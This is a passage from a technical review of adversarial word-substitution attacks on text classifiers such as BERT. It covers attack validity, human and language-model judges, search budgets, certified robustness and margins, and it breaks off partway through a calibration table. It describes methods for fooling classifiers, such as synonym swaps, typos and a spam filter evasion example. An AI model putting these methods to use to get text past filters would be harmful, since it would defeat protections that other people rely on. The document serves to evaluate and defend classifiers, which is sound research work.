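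The table gives the results against BERT, along with an ablation in which Morris and colleagues removed one of the new rules at a time. Success rates are in percent.

| | IMDB | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, stricter rules | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| Success rate, stricter rules | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
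| Without the grammar check | 15.0 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| Without the sentence threshold | 45.0 | 22.9 | 28.7 |
| Without the word threshold | 87.1 | 74.6 | 52.9 |

The word threshold caused most of the drop in attack success, and the grammar check had little effect. On IMDB, the attack without a word threshold succeeded slightly more often than the original TextFooler, which has a word threshold, though a looser one. The sentence threshold alone therefore blocked almost no attacks on that dataset. An IMDB review is a couple of hundred words long, so a few substitutions probably move its vector very little. The sentence threshold had more effect on the much shorter sentences of Rotten Tomatoes.

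Morris and colleagues conclude that models like BERT are relatively robust to current synonym attacks when the changes must preserve meaning and grammar. But strict thresholds can exclude valid changes. In a random sample of ten film review sentences, TextFooler changed BERT's label for nine, while the attack with stricter thresholds changed it for only one. One of the eight sentences on which only TextFooler succeeded was from a negative review and ended "this could be a passable date film". TextFooler replaced "passable" with "presentable", and most readers would surely give both versions the same label.

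Training on invalid examples can also harm a classifier. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples from the Rotten Tomatoes training set, and adding them to BERT's training data slightly lowered its test accuracy. Adding the 825 examples from the stricter attack slightly raised it. Wrong labels are a likely reason for the difference, although the TextFooler set was also about nine times as large. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

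### The same meaning or the same label

An edit that preserves a text's meaning can still change its correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

It is probably more common for an edit to change a text's meaning but leave its correct label unchanged. A news story edited to say that a company's shares fell instead of rose is still a business story. Ming and colleagues relied on this when they replaced the drugs and diseases in medical articles and kept the labels for the type of study. A rule that attacks must preserve meaning is therefore often stricter than validity requires, and the direct test is to have people label the altered texts.

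Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested whether people still give altered reviews their original labels. They ran nine word-level attacks against DistilBERT on film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Each of 378 participants labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews as positive or negative, without knowing which had been altered. Participants gave the altered reviews their original label 71.86 percent of the time. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put the other 28.14 percent in a different class. However, participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.22 percent of the unaltered reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

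We can estimate how many labels really changed by assuming that people label altered reviews as reliably as unaltered ones. If v is the share of altered reviews whose correct label has changed, then

share given the original label = 0.8878 × (1 − v) + 0.1122 × v

For all nine attacks together, v comes to 22 percent. The attacks differ widely:

| Attack | Given the original label | Estimated share of labels changed |
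|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 4% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 18% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 23% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 43% |

PWWS takes its substitutes from WordNet, a database of synonyms. BERT-Attack and BAE both use a masked language model, which may propose a word with the opposite meaning. Some of BAE's reviews may have become ambiguous rather than reversed, since readers who can only guess would also split about evenly.

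TextFooler does well in this test, but the same participants thought it preserved meaning poorly. They gave it an average of 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4, roughly midway between "somehow" and "almost". A review can evidently lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive or negative.

Even a label test depends on the original label being right. In one sentence from the random sample by Morris and colleagues, a reviewer writes that missteps take a fascinating story and "send it down the path of the mundane". Most readers would call this a bad review, but BERT labels it positive. The dataset must label it positive too, since Morris and colleagues attack only texts where the classifier's label matches the dataset's. When TextFooler replaces "riveting" with "scintillating" and "send" with "dispatched", BERT changes its label to negative, so the attack counts as a success even though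 it corrects BERT's mistake.

### Human filtering in AdvGLUE

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used human labels to build AdvGLUE, a fixed collection of altered texts for five language tasks, including SST-2. They attacked versions of BERT and RoBERTa and kept only the altered texts that fooled all of them. For word-level attacks, they also dropped any text with more than 15 percent of its words changed. Five trained online workers then labelled each remaining text, which stayed in the collection if at least four of them chose the original label.

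After this filtering, no attack had a success rate above 11 percent on any task. On SST-2, TextFooler's rate fell from 95.38 to 8.97 percent. The paper's abstract attributes the drop to the attacks, stating that around 90 percent of their examples either change the meaning or mislead human annotators.

The paper's breakdown does not support that figure. Automatic filters removed 60 to 80 percent of the examples before anyone judged them, because they failed to fool the other models or changed too many words. Of the judged examples, 30 to 40 percent failed because the workers disagreed on the label, and another 20 to 30 percent failed because they agreed on a new one. At the middle of each range, 1,000 successful attacks would lose 700 texts to the filters, 105 to disagreement and 75 to a changed label, leaving 120. So about 60 percent of the judged texts were ambiguous or invalid, and the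 share among the filtered texts is unknown.

The workers agreed more about misspelled texts than about texts with synonyms swapped in. On SST-2, before filtering, their Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement) was 0.50 for TextBugger's misspellings and only 0.20 for TextFooler's synonym substitutions. A reader can work out that "bybble up" means "bubble up", but cannot recover the original word from a bad synonym.

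The workers judged only the labels, so some odd sentences remain. In one, the attack replaced the reviewer's "less" with "smaller", so a clever idea is "far smaller funny than the original". The reviewer's verdict is still clear despite the broken grammar.

AdvGLUE shows that valid adversarial examples exist and that classifiers fail on them. The larger version of BERT labels 93.23 percent of ordinary SST-2 sentences correctly, but only 33.03 percent of the AdvGLUE ones. The second score is low partly because every machine-altered word-level example was selected for having already fooled other models of the same kind. The score therefore doesn't measure what share of ordinary reviews an attacker could alter successfully.

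### Language models as judges

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models instead. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, began with a human baseline. Five of the paper's authors scored how well altered texts kept the original meaning, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). The last column is calculated from the other two, and all figures are percentages:

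| Attack | Success rate | Success rate without invalid texts | Share of successes judged invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6 | 11.7 | 88.3 |
| TextFooler | 98.8 | 17.8 | 82.0 |
| GeneticAttack (faster version) | 94.3 | 28.8 | 69.5 |
| PWWS | 87.6 | 29.0 | 66.9 |
| A2T | 80.1 | 45.2 | 43.6 |

Zhou and colleagues summarise this as "up to 87.9%" invalid examples. BAE's success rate fell by that many percentage points, which is close to the share of its successes that were invalid. The texts had passed the attacks' own checks and scored about 95 out of 100 on BERTScore, a common similarity measure based on word vectors.

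Zhou and colleagues found that 82 percent of TextFooler's successes are invalid, while Dyrmishi and colleagues found that only about 4 percent have a changed label. The texts and attack settings differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Zhou and colleagues asked about meaning and Dyrmishi and colleagues asked for a label. The label is the relevant standard for deciding whether a classifier answered correctly.

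GPT-4 gave similar totals to the human judges, for example 13.3 percent for BAE and 20.0 percent for TextFooler. To get a cheaper judge, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 score about 13,700 altered texts and used 12,000 of them to fine-tune TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion weights. The fine-tuned model gave exactly the same score as people 86 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-4. Both came within one point of the human score 99 percent of the time.

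Agreement within one point is a weak test of a judge. The average scores in the main experiments are all between 1.2 and 2.7, so a judge that always answered 2 might also do well. A single point can also decide whether a text counts as valid. TextFooler's success rate against BERT on Rotten Tomatoes is 93.9 percent before filtering. It drops to 50.3 percent if valid texts need a score of at least 2, and to 16.0 percent if they need at least 3.

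Language models now write altered texts as well as judge them. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (2026) is a recent example of work on this kind of attack. When a model rewrites a whole passage, there may be no pairs of old and new words to compare. A word threshold like the one Morris and colleagues used then does not apply, and the passage must be judged as a whole. If a similar model does the judging, it may well miss the same shifts in meaning as the model that wrote the passage.

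### Correcting a success rate

Suppose that 90 of 100 attacks succeed and that 87.9 percent of the resulting texts are invalid. The number of valid successes is

90 × (1 − 0.879) = 10.9

or about 11. It would be a mistake to conclude that only 11 of the 100 texts can be attacked validly. An attack normally stops at the first altered text that changes the classifier's answer. If that text is invalid, a valid one may still have been within reach, so 11 is a lower bound. Finding out about the other 79 texts requires running the attack again, with the stricter rule applied to every candidate during the search.

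In an example from Zhou and colleagues, an IMDB review begins "This is the greatest movie ever", and TextFooler fools the classifier by changing "greatest" to "worst". Filtering afterwards only discards this successful attack. With the scoring model inside the search, the attack rejects "worst" and continues until it fools the classifier with "noblest".

They ran both procedures against BERT, which makes it possible to compare the success rates. A valid text here needs a score of at least 3 from their fine-tuned model:

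| Dataset | BAE, filtered afterwards | BAE, rerun with the rule | TextFooler, filtered afterwards | TextFooler, rerun with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 1.3% | 40.0% | 5.9% | 43.2% |
| IMDB | 1.4% | 47.9% | 19.2% | 52.1% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 4.9% | 54.0% | 16.0% | 58.0% |
| SST-2 | 2.2% | 82.8% | 17.2% | 68.8% |
| Yelp | 0.5% | 68.0% | 16.8% | 71.0% |

The rerun figures are probably too high, because a search that tries many candidates will also find some that the judge wrongly accepts. One published example changes "it really wasn't worth seeing" to "it almost wasn't needed seeing", which doesn't clearly express the same opinion. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes testing for such mistakes by attacking the constraints directly.

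GPT-4 did not judge texts during the search, so it provides a partial check on the results. Averaged over four attacks on Rotten Tomatoes, the rerun had a success rate of 52.3 percent, which fell to 37.8 percent after GPT-4 removed the texts it considered invalid. The ordinary attacks had a success rate of 25.6 percent after the same filtering. On SST-2, the filtered rates were 42.5 percent for the rerun and 19.2 percent for the ordinary attacks. The rerun was slower, taking an average of 34 seconds to find each successful example on Rotten Tomatoes, compared with 3 seconds for the ordinary attacks.

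When Zhou and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.95 from the Universal Sentence Encoder, the success rate on Rotten Tomatoes fell to 4.7 percent, or 3.5 percent counting only the examples that GPT-4 accepted. Most of the remaining examples were valid, but the threshold had excluded the great majority of the valid examples that the attacks would otherwise have found. A strict threshold may also partly explain the low success rates that Morris and colleagues obtained, but they used a different encoder, so these results don't show how much.

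The choice of standard can greatly change accuracy under attack. In Wang and Lin's results for BERT on SST-2, TextFooler flips 84.95 percent of all sentences and leaves 6.59 percent correctly labelled. If 4 percent of the flips were invalid and counted as failed attacks, BERT's accuracy under attack would be about 10 percent. If 82 percent were invalid, it would be about 76 percent. These shares come from other experiments, so neither result is an estimate for BERT. Both are upper limits, because rerunning the attack could produce valid flips for some of the sentences whose flips were invalid.

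### What a real attacker has to preserve

Some attackers don't care whether their text is ungrammatical or looks suspicious. In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question the assumption that changes have to go unnoticed, and argue that research should start from security tasks and the aims of real attackers. A spammer, for instance, can accept misspellings as long as some recipients understand the message and respond.

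Morris and colleagues make a similar point about people who share illegal copies of documents. The people who read these copies know that someone has altered the file and don't mind, provided the content is intact. But someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar and a natural style, because a teacher will read it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues object that most malicious text is ultimately meant for people, who may not fall for a phishing message that reads strangely. Their participants thought a computer had altered 60.33 percent of the altered reviews, compared with 21.43 percent of the unaltered ones. But the questionnaire had warned them that a program might have replaced some words, and people reading their mail get no such warning. Dyrmishi and colleagues accept that the right criteria depend on the use, and ask researchers to state which system and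 what kind of attacker they have in mind.

The spammer still has to keep the message's purpose intact. If the reworded message no longer advertises anything, the filter is right to let it through.

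## How the attack's search limits what its score shows

A text can survive an attack because no allowed change would flip its label, or because the attack missed a change that would. Accuracy under attack counts the text as correct in both cases, so it can make a classifier look more robust than it is, even if every adversarial example in the test is valid.

### Bounds from both sides

Robust accuracy covers every allowed change, so it doesn't depend on a search, but researchers can rarely compute it. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker replace every word of an IMDB review with one of up to eight similar words, which gave the median review 10^31 possible versions.

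They bounded robust accuracy from both sides instead. An attack gives the upper bound. The lower bound is certified accuracy, the share of texts for which a proof shows that no allowed change alters the correct label. For one fixed set of allowed changes,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The first inequality holds because the proof covers every version of a text, so a certified text always counts towards robust accuracy. The second holds because no attack can succeed on a text if the classifier labels every version of it correctly.

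Jia and colleagues computed both bounds for convolutional networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. Their attack was a genetic search, the same kind that GAversary uses. All figures are percentages:

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 7.9 |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 0.3 | 35.2 |
| For certification | 74.2 | 75.0 |

The bounds for the third network leave only eight reviews undecided, but the second network's robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3 to 35.2 percent. A stronger attack might change the second network's predictions on many more reviews, or the proof method might be too weak to certify reviews that are safe.

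The inequality holds only if the attack and the proof use the same set of changes. In the original version of the genetic attack, replacing one word could change which replacements were allowed for others, and the attack could replace the same word repeatedly and drift from its meaning. Jia and colleagues fixed each word's list of substitutes in advance, based on the original review, and allowed one replacement per word. TextFooler could fool a certified classifier with a word that isn't on the list without contradicting the proof.

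### Trying every version

If the set of allowed changes is small enough, a computer can test all of it. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) for film review sentences with up to three typos. Each letter had one permitted replacement, a letter next to it on the keyboard. The sentence "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, which gives 26 versions with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in all. The longest sentence had about 1.4 million versions.

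They compared this exhaustive search with HotFlip, the gradient-based attack, on networks that read text letter by letter:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Accuracy under every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| With random typos added | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial, using HotFlip | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| For certification | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

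The adversarially trained network is the most robust of the four when measured by accuracy under HotFlip. But for 49 percent of the sentences, HotFlip failed to find a version that would fool this network, even though one existed. One of the changes it missed was a single typo, "sern" for "seen". Under exhaustive search, the network trained for certification is 47 points more accurate than the adversarially trained one.

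The gap between HotFlip and exhaustive search was much smaller in two other experiments. When Huang and colleagues allowed up to three synonyms instead of typos, no sentence had more than 5,136 versions, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 76.8 percent under HotFlip and 74.6 percent under exhaustive search. Huang and colleagues suggest that the gap grows with the number of versions. That can't be the only factor, because AG News texts with up to two typos have as many as 260,282 versions and the gap there was just 3.9 points. Without the exhaustive search, there would have been no way to tell which of these HotFlip scores were close to the worst-case accuracy.

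### Queries and words changed

An attack's query limit can greatly change its score against the same classifier. Suppose that 1 percent of a text's allowed versions fool the classifier and an attacker tries versions at random. The chance that none of 100 queries fools the classifier is 0.99^100, or 37 percent. For 1,000 queries, it is about 0.004 percent.

Gupta and colleagues note that a lower query limit raises the classifier's score, and they set no limit in their experiments, to make the test as hard as possible for the defences. An attack without a query limit can still end early, as TextFooler does when it reaches the end of its word list.

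In practice, attacks often differ in several ways at once. Singh and colleagues attacked WordCNN on Rotten Tomatoes with three methods:

| Attack | Accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.83% | | |
| A2T | 44.28% | 13.68% | 15.56 |
| BAE | 27.58% | 12.85% | 59.25 |
| GAversary | 5.82% | 21.37% | 91.72 |

Accuracy falls as the number of queries rises, but these results don't show how much of the fall comes from the extra queries, because GAversary also changes far more words than the other two attacks and each attack has its own source of substitutes. The paper also gives two sizes for GAversary's population of altered texts, 60 in the description and 20 in the table of settings, so it is unclear how extensive its search was.

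The number of queries is also a poor predictor of computing time. GAversary took 66 seconds on a subset of the reviews, while BAE took 666 seconds despite making fewer queries. BAE probably spends much of that time running the language model that proposes its substitutes. An attacker who pays a service for each query would still pay less with BAE.

### Different searches under the same rules

To isolate the effect of the search, researchers have to keep the allowed changes constant. TextFooler's original paper reported higher success rates than the older GeneticAttack, but TextFooler also had looser rules. Morris and colleagues therefore ran both search methods under each of two sets of rules, TextFooler's own and their stricter ones. TextFooler's search is greedy: it settles one word at a time and never goes back. They attacked BERT on 1,000 texts from Rotten Tomatoes:

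| | Greedy, loose rules | Genetic, loose rules | Greedy, strict rules | Genetic, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 91.1% | 95.0% | 10.6% | 12.0% |
| Words changed | 18.9% | 17.2% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Queries per text | 77.0 | 3,225.7 | 27.1 | 4,431.6 |

The genetic search succeeded more often than TextFooler under both sets of rules, so TextFooler's reported advantage came from looser rules. But the genetic search used 42 times as many queries under the loose rules and 164 times as many under the strict ones.

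Under the loose rules, 8.9 percent of texts survived the greedy search and 5.0 percent survived the genetic search, so BERT looked nearly twice as robust against the greedy one. Under the strict rules, the gap was 1.4 points, which could easily have been due to chance if the two searches had used separate samples. Because they attacked the same texts, counting the texts that only one search flipped would show whether chance explains the gap.

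Small gaps between success rates call for caution, because the same paper reports two rates for TextFooler against BERT on this dataset, 86.6 percent in its main results and 91.1 percent in the comparison. This 4.5-point difference is larger than either gap between the search methods. It may have arisen because Morris and colleagues rebuilt the attack with TextAttack for the comparison.

### Why average effort can mislead

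Many papers report the average number of queries or the average replacement rate (the share of words that an attack changes) as separate measures of robustness. Gupta and colleagues treat the average number of queries as a measure of the attacker's effort and expect it to rise with robustness. Meng and colleagues interpret the replacement rate in the same way.

The average number of queries per successful attack can fall when a classifier becomes more robust. Suppose an attack changes the classifier's label on 50 texts after 20 queries each and on another 50 after 200 each, for an average of 110. If a defence then makes the second 50 texts impossible to flip, the average drops to 20, and the classifier looks easier to attack.

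Jia and colleagues counted the words changed in successful attacks. Against an ordinary network, the genetic attack sometimes changed two words of a review and sometimes 15. Against the network trained for certification, it either succeeded after changing a couple of words or failed. The more robust network would therefore probably have the lower replacement rate.

Including failed attacks does not fully solve the problem, because their query counts depend on when the attack stops. Morris and colleagues' greedy search used fewer queries under the strict rules, even though it succeeded much less often. A likely reason for the lower query count is that the rules eliminated most substitutes before they reached the classifier. An average number of queries is hard to interpret without knowing the success rate, the stopping rule and which texts the average covers.

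The number of words an attack changes is also only an upper limit on the number needed to change the label. A greedy attack may replace six words when replacing a different pair would have been enough, because its search can find a change that works without finding the smallest one.

### Accuracy at several budgets

A curve of accuracy against the attacker's budget avoids most of these difficulties. At a budget of zero, the curve starts at clean accuracy. At every later point it shows the share of all test texts that are still correctly labelled, so failed attacks stay in the count. These curves for two classifiers are invented:

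| Queries allowed | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 90% |
| 50 | 70% | 60% |
| 500 | 20% | 45% |

A is the better choice if a service can reliably block anyone who sends more than 50 queries per text, and B is better against an attacker who can send more. Testing only one query budget would not show that the better choice depends on the budget.

If the query limit doesn't affect the order in which the attack tries things, researchers can plot accuracy against queries from a single run at the largest budget. They record the query at which each text's predicted label flips and read off the accuracy at every smaller budget. They can do the same for the number of words changed in a greedy attack. The limit on changed words should suit the length of the text. Meng and colleagues allow their own attack to replace up to 20 words, which is a small part of a long film review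 but could be every word of a short sentence.

Huang and colleagues published accuracy curves for one to six changes per sentence. With synonyms, accuracy under HotFlip levelled off at the larger numbers of changes, but exhaustive search still found new adversarial examples. A flat curve can therefore mean that the search is failing to find the remaining vulnerable texts. Exhaustive search required too much computation at four typos or six synonyms.

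Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, plotted two scores for RoBERTa against the degree of change to the text. They generated at least 100 versions of each text at each degree. The average score is the share of versions that the model labels correctly. The worst-case score counts a text as correct only if the model labels all of its versions correctly. On SST-2 with small numbers of typos, the average score stayed high while the worst-case score fell considerably.

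They also compared versions made by fixed rules with versions aimed at the words that most affected the model's probabilities. The aimed versions fooled the model more often on average, yet the rule-based ones produced the lower worst-case scores. Chen and colleagues think that aiming at a few important words narrows the search too much. (The probabilities can also misguide an attack if they are extreme.)

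To summarise a curve in one number, Chen and colleagues start with the score at the highest degree of change and work down. At each step they multiply the running total by β and add 1 − β times the next score. With β = 0.5 and scores of 10, 40 and 80 percent, from the most altered texts to the least, the result is 52.5 percent. The least altered texts get half the weight because Chen and colleagues consider them more likely to be valid. The paper states that a smaller β gives more weight to heavily altered texts, but its formula does the opposite. With β = 0.2, the same scores give 70.8 percent. Publishing the whole curve removes the need to choose β.

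### Combining attacks text by text

A real attacker can try a second method on a text when the first one fails. If one attack leaves 40 of 100 texts correctly labelled and another leaves 50, the mean is 45, but the number that survive both could be anything from 0 to 40. It is 40 if the second attack fails on every text that survived the first, and 0 if it succeeds on all of them. A reader can't narrow this range from a table that gives only the two totals.

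For WordCNN on Rotten Tomatoes, the mean accuracy under A2T, BAE and GAversary is 25.9 percent. Accuracy under GAversary alone is 5.8 percent, so the model can classify no more than 5.8 percent of the texts correctly under all three attacks. Even accuracy under the strongest single attack may overstate robustness, because the other attacks may flip some of the texts that it fails to flip.

Researchers should therefore record each attack's results text by text and count a text as correct only if every attack fails. To limit the computation, they can run the fastest attack first and try slower ones only on the texts it fails to flip. They can repeat an attack with random steps in the same way, counting a text as flipped if any run succeeds.

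If the attacks use different sets of changes, the combined score is an upper bound on robust accuracy against changes from any one of those sets, but it does not cover mixtures of them. A classifier might label a review correctly after any single misspelling or any single synonym swap on a list, but mislabel it when an attacker uses one of each.

Chen and colleagues tested eight kinds of change, including typos, look-alike letters, synonyms, new sentence structures and irrelevant additions. RoBERTa's scores differed substantially between kinds, so the researchers recommend against judging a model by a single attack. Their reports give a separate score for each kind, which helps developers find a weakness. The share of texts that the model still classifies correctly under every kind of change would be more useful for estimating the risk from an attacker who can choose among them.

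### Stored texts and adapted attacks

A stored collection of adversarial texts such as AdvGLUE takes little computation to use and gives every model the same test. However, its creators searched for weak points in other models, not the one being tested. Meng and colleagues argue that such collections are easier than new attacks run on the tested model, although they don't measure the difference. Yoo and Qi measured it on IMDB, where their adversarially trained BERT withstood nearly all the stored texts but only about a third of the new attacks.

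Running a standard attack anew may still not be enough to test a classifier that has a defence, because the attack was not designed for that defence, which may itself have been built to resist the attack. Huang and colleagues trained a network on adversarial examples from HotFlip. The network resisted HotFlip well but failed when they searched without HotFlip's shortcuts. Jia and colleagues describe an earlier study in which models trained against a fast attack still failed against a slower, more thorough one.

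An adapted attack takes the defence into account. Gupta and colleagues trained ATINTER, their rewriting defence, to undo TextFooler's changes, including the intermediate ones. They then tested it against TextFooler and four attacks it had not seen in training, all standard ones from TextAttack. This is a better test than TextFooler alone, but an attack adapted to ATINTER would look for changes that the rewriter leaves in place or makes worse. Against a defence that changes words at random, an adapted attack might send the same text several times and average the answers, so that one chance result doesn't misdirect the search.

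Adapted attacks are hard to standardise because each new defence calls for a different one. Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2023 that there was no established protocol for evaluating the robustness of text classifiers. Chen and colleagues also found no accepted framework that year, and offered their software, RobTest, as a solution. More recent studies still use different tests. Wang and Lin's 2025 benchmark uses TextFooler and TextBugger. In 2026, Liang and colleagues compared attacks under a limit of 100 queries, and Singh and colleagues used three attacks with different rules for changing words. The scores from these studies are not comparable, even where the model and dataset have the same names.

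### Certificates from interval bounds

A certificate replaces the search for a harmful change with a proof that none exists. A simple way to guarantee this would be to give similar words the same vector, so that swapping them could not affect the classifier. Jia and colleagues found that this would erase too much meaning, because each word is similar to the next in a long chain. Of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary, 19,122 would have shared one vector, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

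They used interval bound propagation instead. This method calculates a range for every number inside the network that is wide enough to cover all allowed versions of the text. Suppose a classifier represents each word by two numbers, and an attacker may change the one-word review "dull" to "boring" or "tedious" (all numbers are invented):

| Word | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| boring | 0.8 | 0.3 |
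| tedious | 1.2 | 0.5 |

Across the three words, x_1 ranges from 0.8 to 1.2 and x_2 from 0.2 to 0.5. The first layer of the network computes two new numbers:

h_1 = 2x_1 − x_2

h_2 = −x_1 + 3x_2

The value of h_1 is smallest when x_1 is smallest and x_2 is largest, because x_2 has a negative weight. This gives 2 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1. The largest value is 2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 2.2. The same method gives h_2 a range of −0.6 to 0.7. The network then replaces negative numbers with zero, a common step between layers, so the range of h_2 becomes 0 to 0.7.

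Suppose the logit for "negative" exceeds the logit for "positive" by h_1 − h_2, which is at least 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4. Since this difference is above zero, the classifier must label all three versions negative, and the review is certified.

The actual leads are 1.8 for "dull", 1.2 for "boring" and 1.6 for "tedious", all well above the bound of 0.4. The bound is lower because it allows for a word with the x_1 of "boring" and the x_2 of "tedious", and no such word is on the list. If the network subtracted a further 0.6 from the lead, it would still label all three words correctly, but the bound would fall to −0.2 and the certificate would be lost. Certified accuracy can therefore be lower than robust accuracy.

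For a layer with weights a and a constant b, the general formula uses the midpoint m and half the width w of each input's range:

lower and upper bounds = a·m + b ± |a|·w

The ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, and in an ordinary network they soon become too wide to prove anything. Jia and colleagues therefore trained their networks to keep the ranges narrow, by minimising a weighted sum of the ordinary training error and the largest error the ranges allowed. They also enlarged the set of changes gradually during training, since starting with the full set lowered their convolutional network's certified accuracy by five points. The network learned to transform the word vectors so that the ranges around similar words were smaller. Without this transformation, certified accuracy never exceeded 52.2 percent.

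Training for robustness lowered clean accuracy on IMDB from 89 percent for the ordinary network to 81 percent for the certified one. On SNLI the drop was smaller, from 83 to 79 percent for the simplest model. The IMDB bounds on robust accuracy imply that the certified network is more accurate overall once attackers alter more than about 11 percent of the reviews in the worst allowed way.

Each pass through the training data took two to four times as long as usual. But at test time, certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, compared with over three hours to attack them.

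Huang and colleagues needed a different starting region because they limited the number of changes per text. Separate ranges for every letter would include texts in which all the letters change at once. They took every version with one change and multiplied its difference from the original by the number of changes allowed. If three changes are allowed, any text with three changes is the average of three of the resulting points, so a region that spans all the points contains it. Checking a text this way took two passes through the network, compared with up to 1.4 million for exhaustive search.

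Both studies used small networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds gave no usable certificates for BERT because they became too loose over its many layers.

### Certificates from random substitutions

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids the problem of depth by using only the classifier's outputs, so it works with BERT or any other design. Its method, a form of randomized smoothing, makes many copies of a text, replaces words in each copy at random with synonyms, and has the classifier label them all. The final answer is the most common label.

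The proof relies on similar words sharing many of their random replacements. Suppose each word has ten equally likely replacements, and swapping it for an allowed synonym leaves nine of the ten the same. Swapping one word can then change a label's share of the vote by at most 10 percentage points, and swapping five can change it by at most 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 points. If the correct label starts with 95 percent of the vote, it keeps at least 54 percent after any five swaps and still wins. If it starts with 85 percent, its guaranteed share is only 44 percent, which is too low for a certificate.

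Researchers can't run every possible random copy, so they estimate the vote share from a sample. The certificate therefore holds only with a probability they choose in advance, such as 99.9 percent. Whether a text can be certified at that level depends on the number of copies sampled and the margin of the vote. The certificate applies only to the whole voting procedure, so BERT run once on the text has no such guarantee.

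Ye and colleagues reported better certified results for SAFER than for earlier methods on IMDB and Amazon reviews, and believed they were the first to reach a useful certified accuracy with a model as large as BERT. Two years later, *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* found that SAFER gained some robustness but lowered clean accuracy from 96 to 82 percent, probably because its random replacements connect many words with unrelated meanings. The effect evidently varies with the data and settings, since in Gupta and colleagues' experiments on Rotten Tomatoes, SAFER slightly raised clean accuracy but made the classifier less robust.

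The 2022 paper's own method, CISS, had a certified accuracy of 76.45 percent on IMDB and 90.58 percent on Yelp, about seven points above the next best method on each.

### Changes outside the list

A certificate covers only the changes on its list. Jia and colleagues' proofs allow for replaced words, but not for inserted or deleted ones, and their lists contain no misspellings. About half of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary have no listed substitutes. For those words the proof covers only the original spelling, so a single typo in one of them could change the classifier's label for a certified review.

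A shorter list also makes certification easier. If the list were empty, every correctly labelled text would be certified, and certified accuracy would equal clean accuracy. The 76.45 percent for CISS and the 74.2 percent for Jia and colleagues' network are both results for IMDB, but they are comparable only if the two lists are the same. A longer list gives a stronger guarantee if the substitutes are valid. If a list allowed "good" to become "bad", a certified classifier would have to give both versions of a review the same label.

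## Confidence as a measure and as a source of false robustness

Accuracy counts a correct answer given with 51 percent confidence the same as one given with 99 percent. The first answer is usually much easier to overturn, so the probabilities can show an attack's effect before any label changes. Attacks such as TextFooler also use these probabilities to choose their next change. If the probabilities carry little information, the attack may fail even though the classifier is no more robust.

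### The margin

The margin is the logit of the correct label minus the highest logit among the other labels:

m = z_y − max over k ≠ y of z_k

It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how far the logits must move before the label changes. With two labels, softmax turns the margin into the probability of the correct label:

p_y = 1 / (1 + exp(−m))

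For the film review about "impossibly contrived situations", the margin is 2.0 − 0.5, or 1.5. An edit that lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.82 to 0.55 reduces the margin by 87 percent, to 0.2, but does not change accuracy.

Suppose two classifiers each keep 80 of 100 labels under the same attack. If the average margin on those 80 texts is 3 for one classifier and 0.3 for the other, a slightly better search would probably flip many more of the second classifier's labels. But this comparison works only if the two models' logits are on similar scales, because doubling every logit doubles every margin without changing any label.

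The fall in probability has a different problem, because it depends on the starting margin. Reducing the margin from 1 to 0 lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.73 to 0.50, but reducing it from 6 to 5 lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.993.

### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of answers it gets right. Of all the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80 percent should be correct. Researchers usually measure the disagreement by expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of texts:

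ECE = Σ over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

Here is an invented example with 100 texts and two bins:

| Confidence | Texts | Mean confidence | Correct answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 75% | 40 | 60% | 26 (65%) | 5 points |
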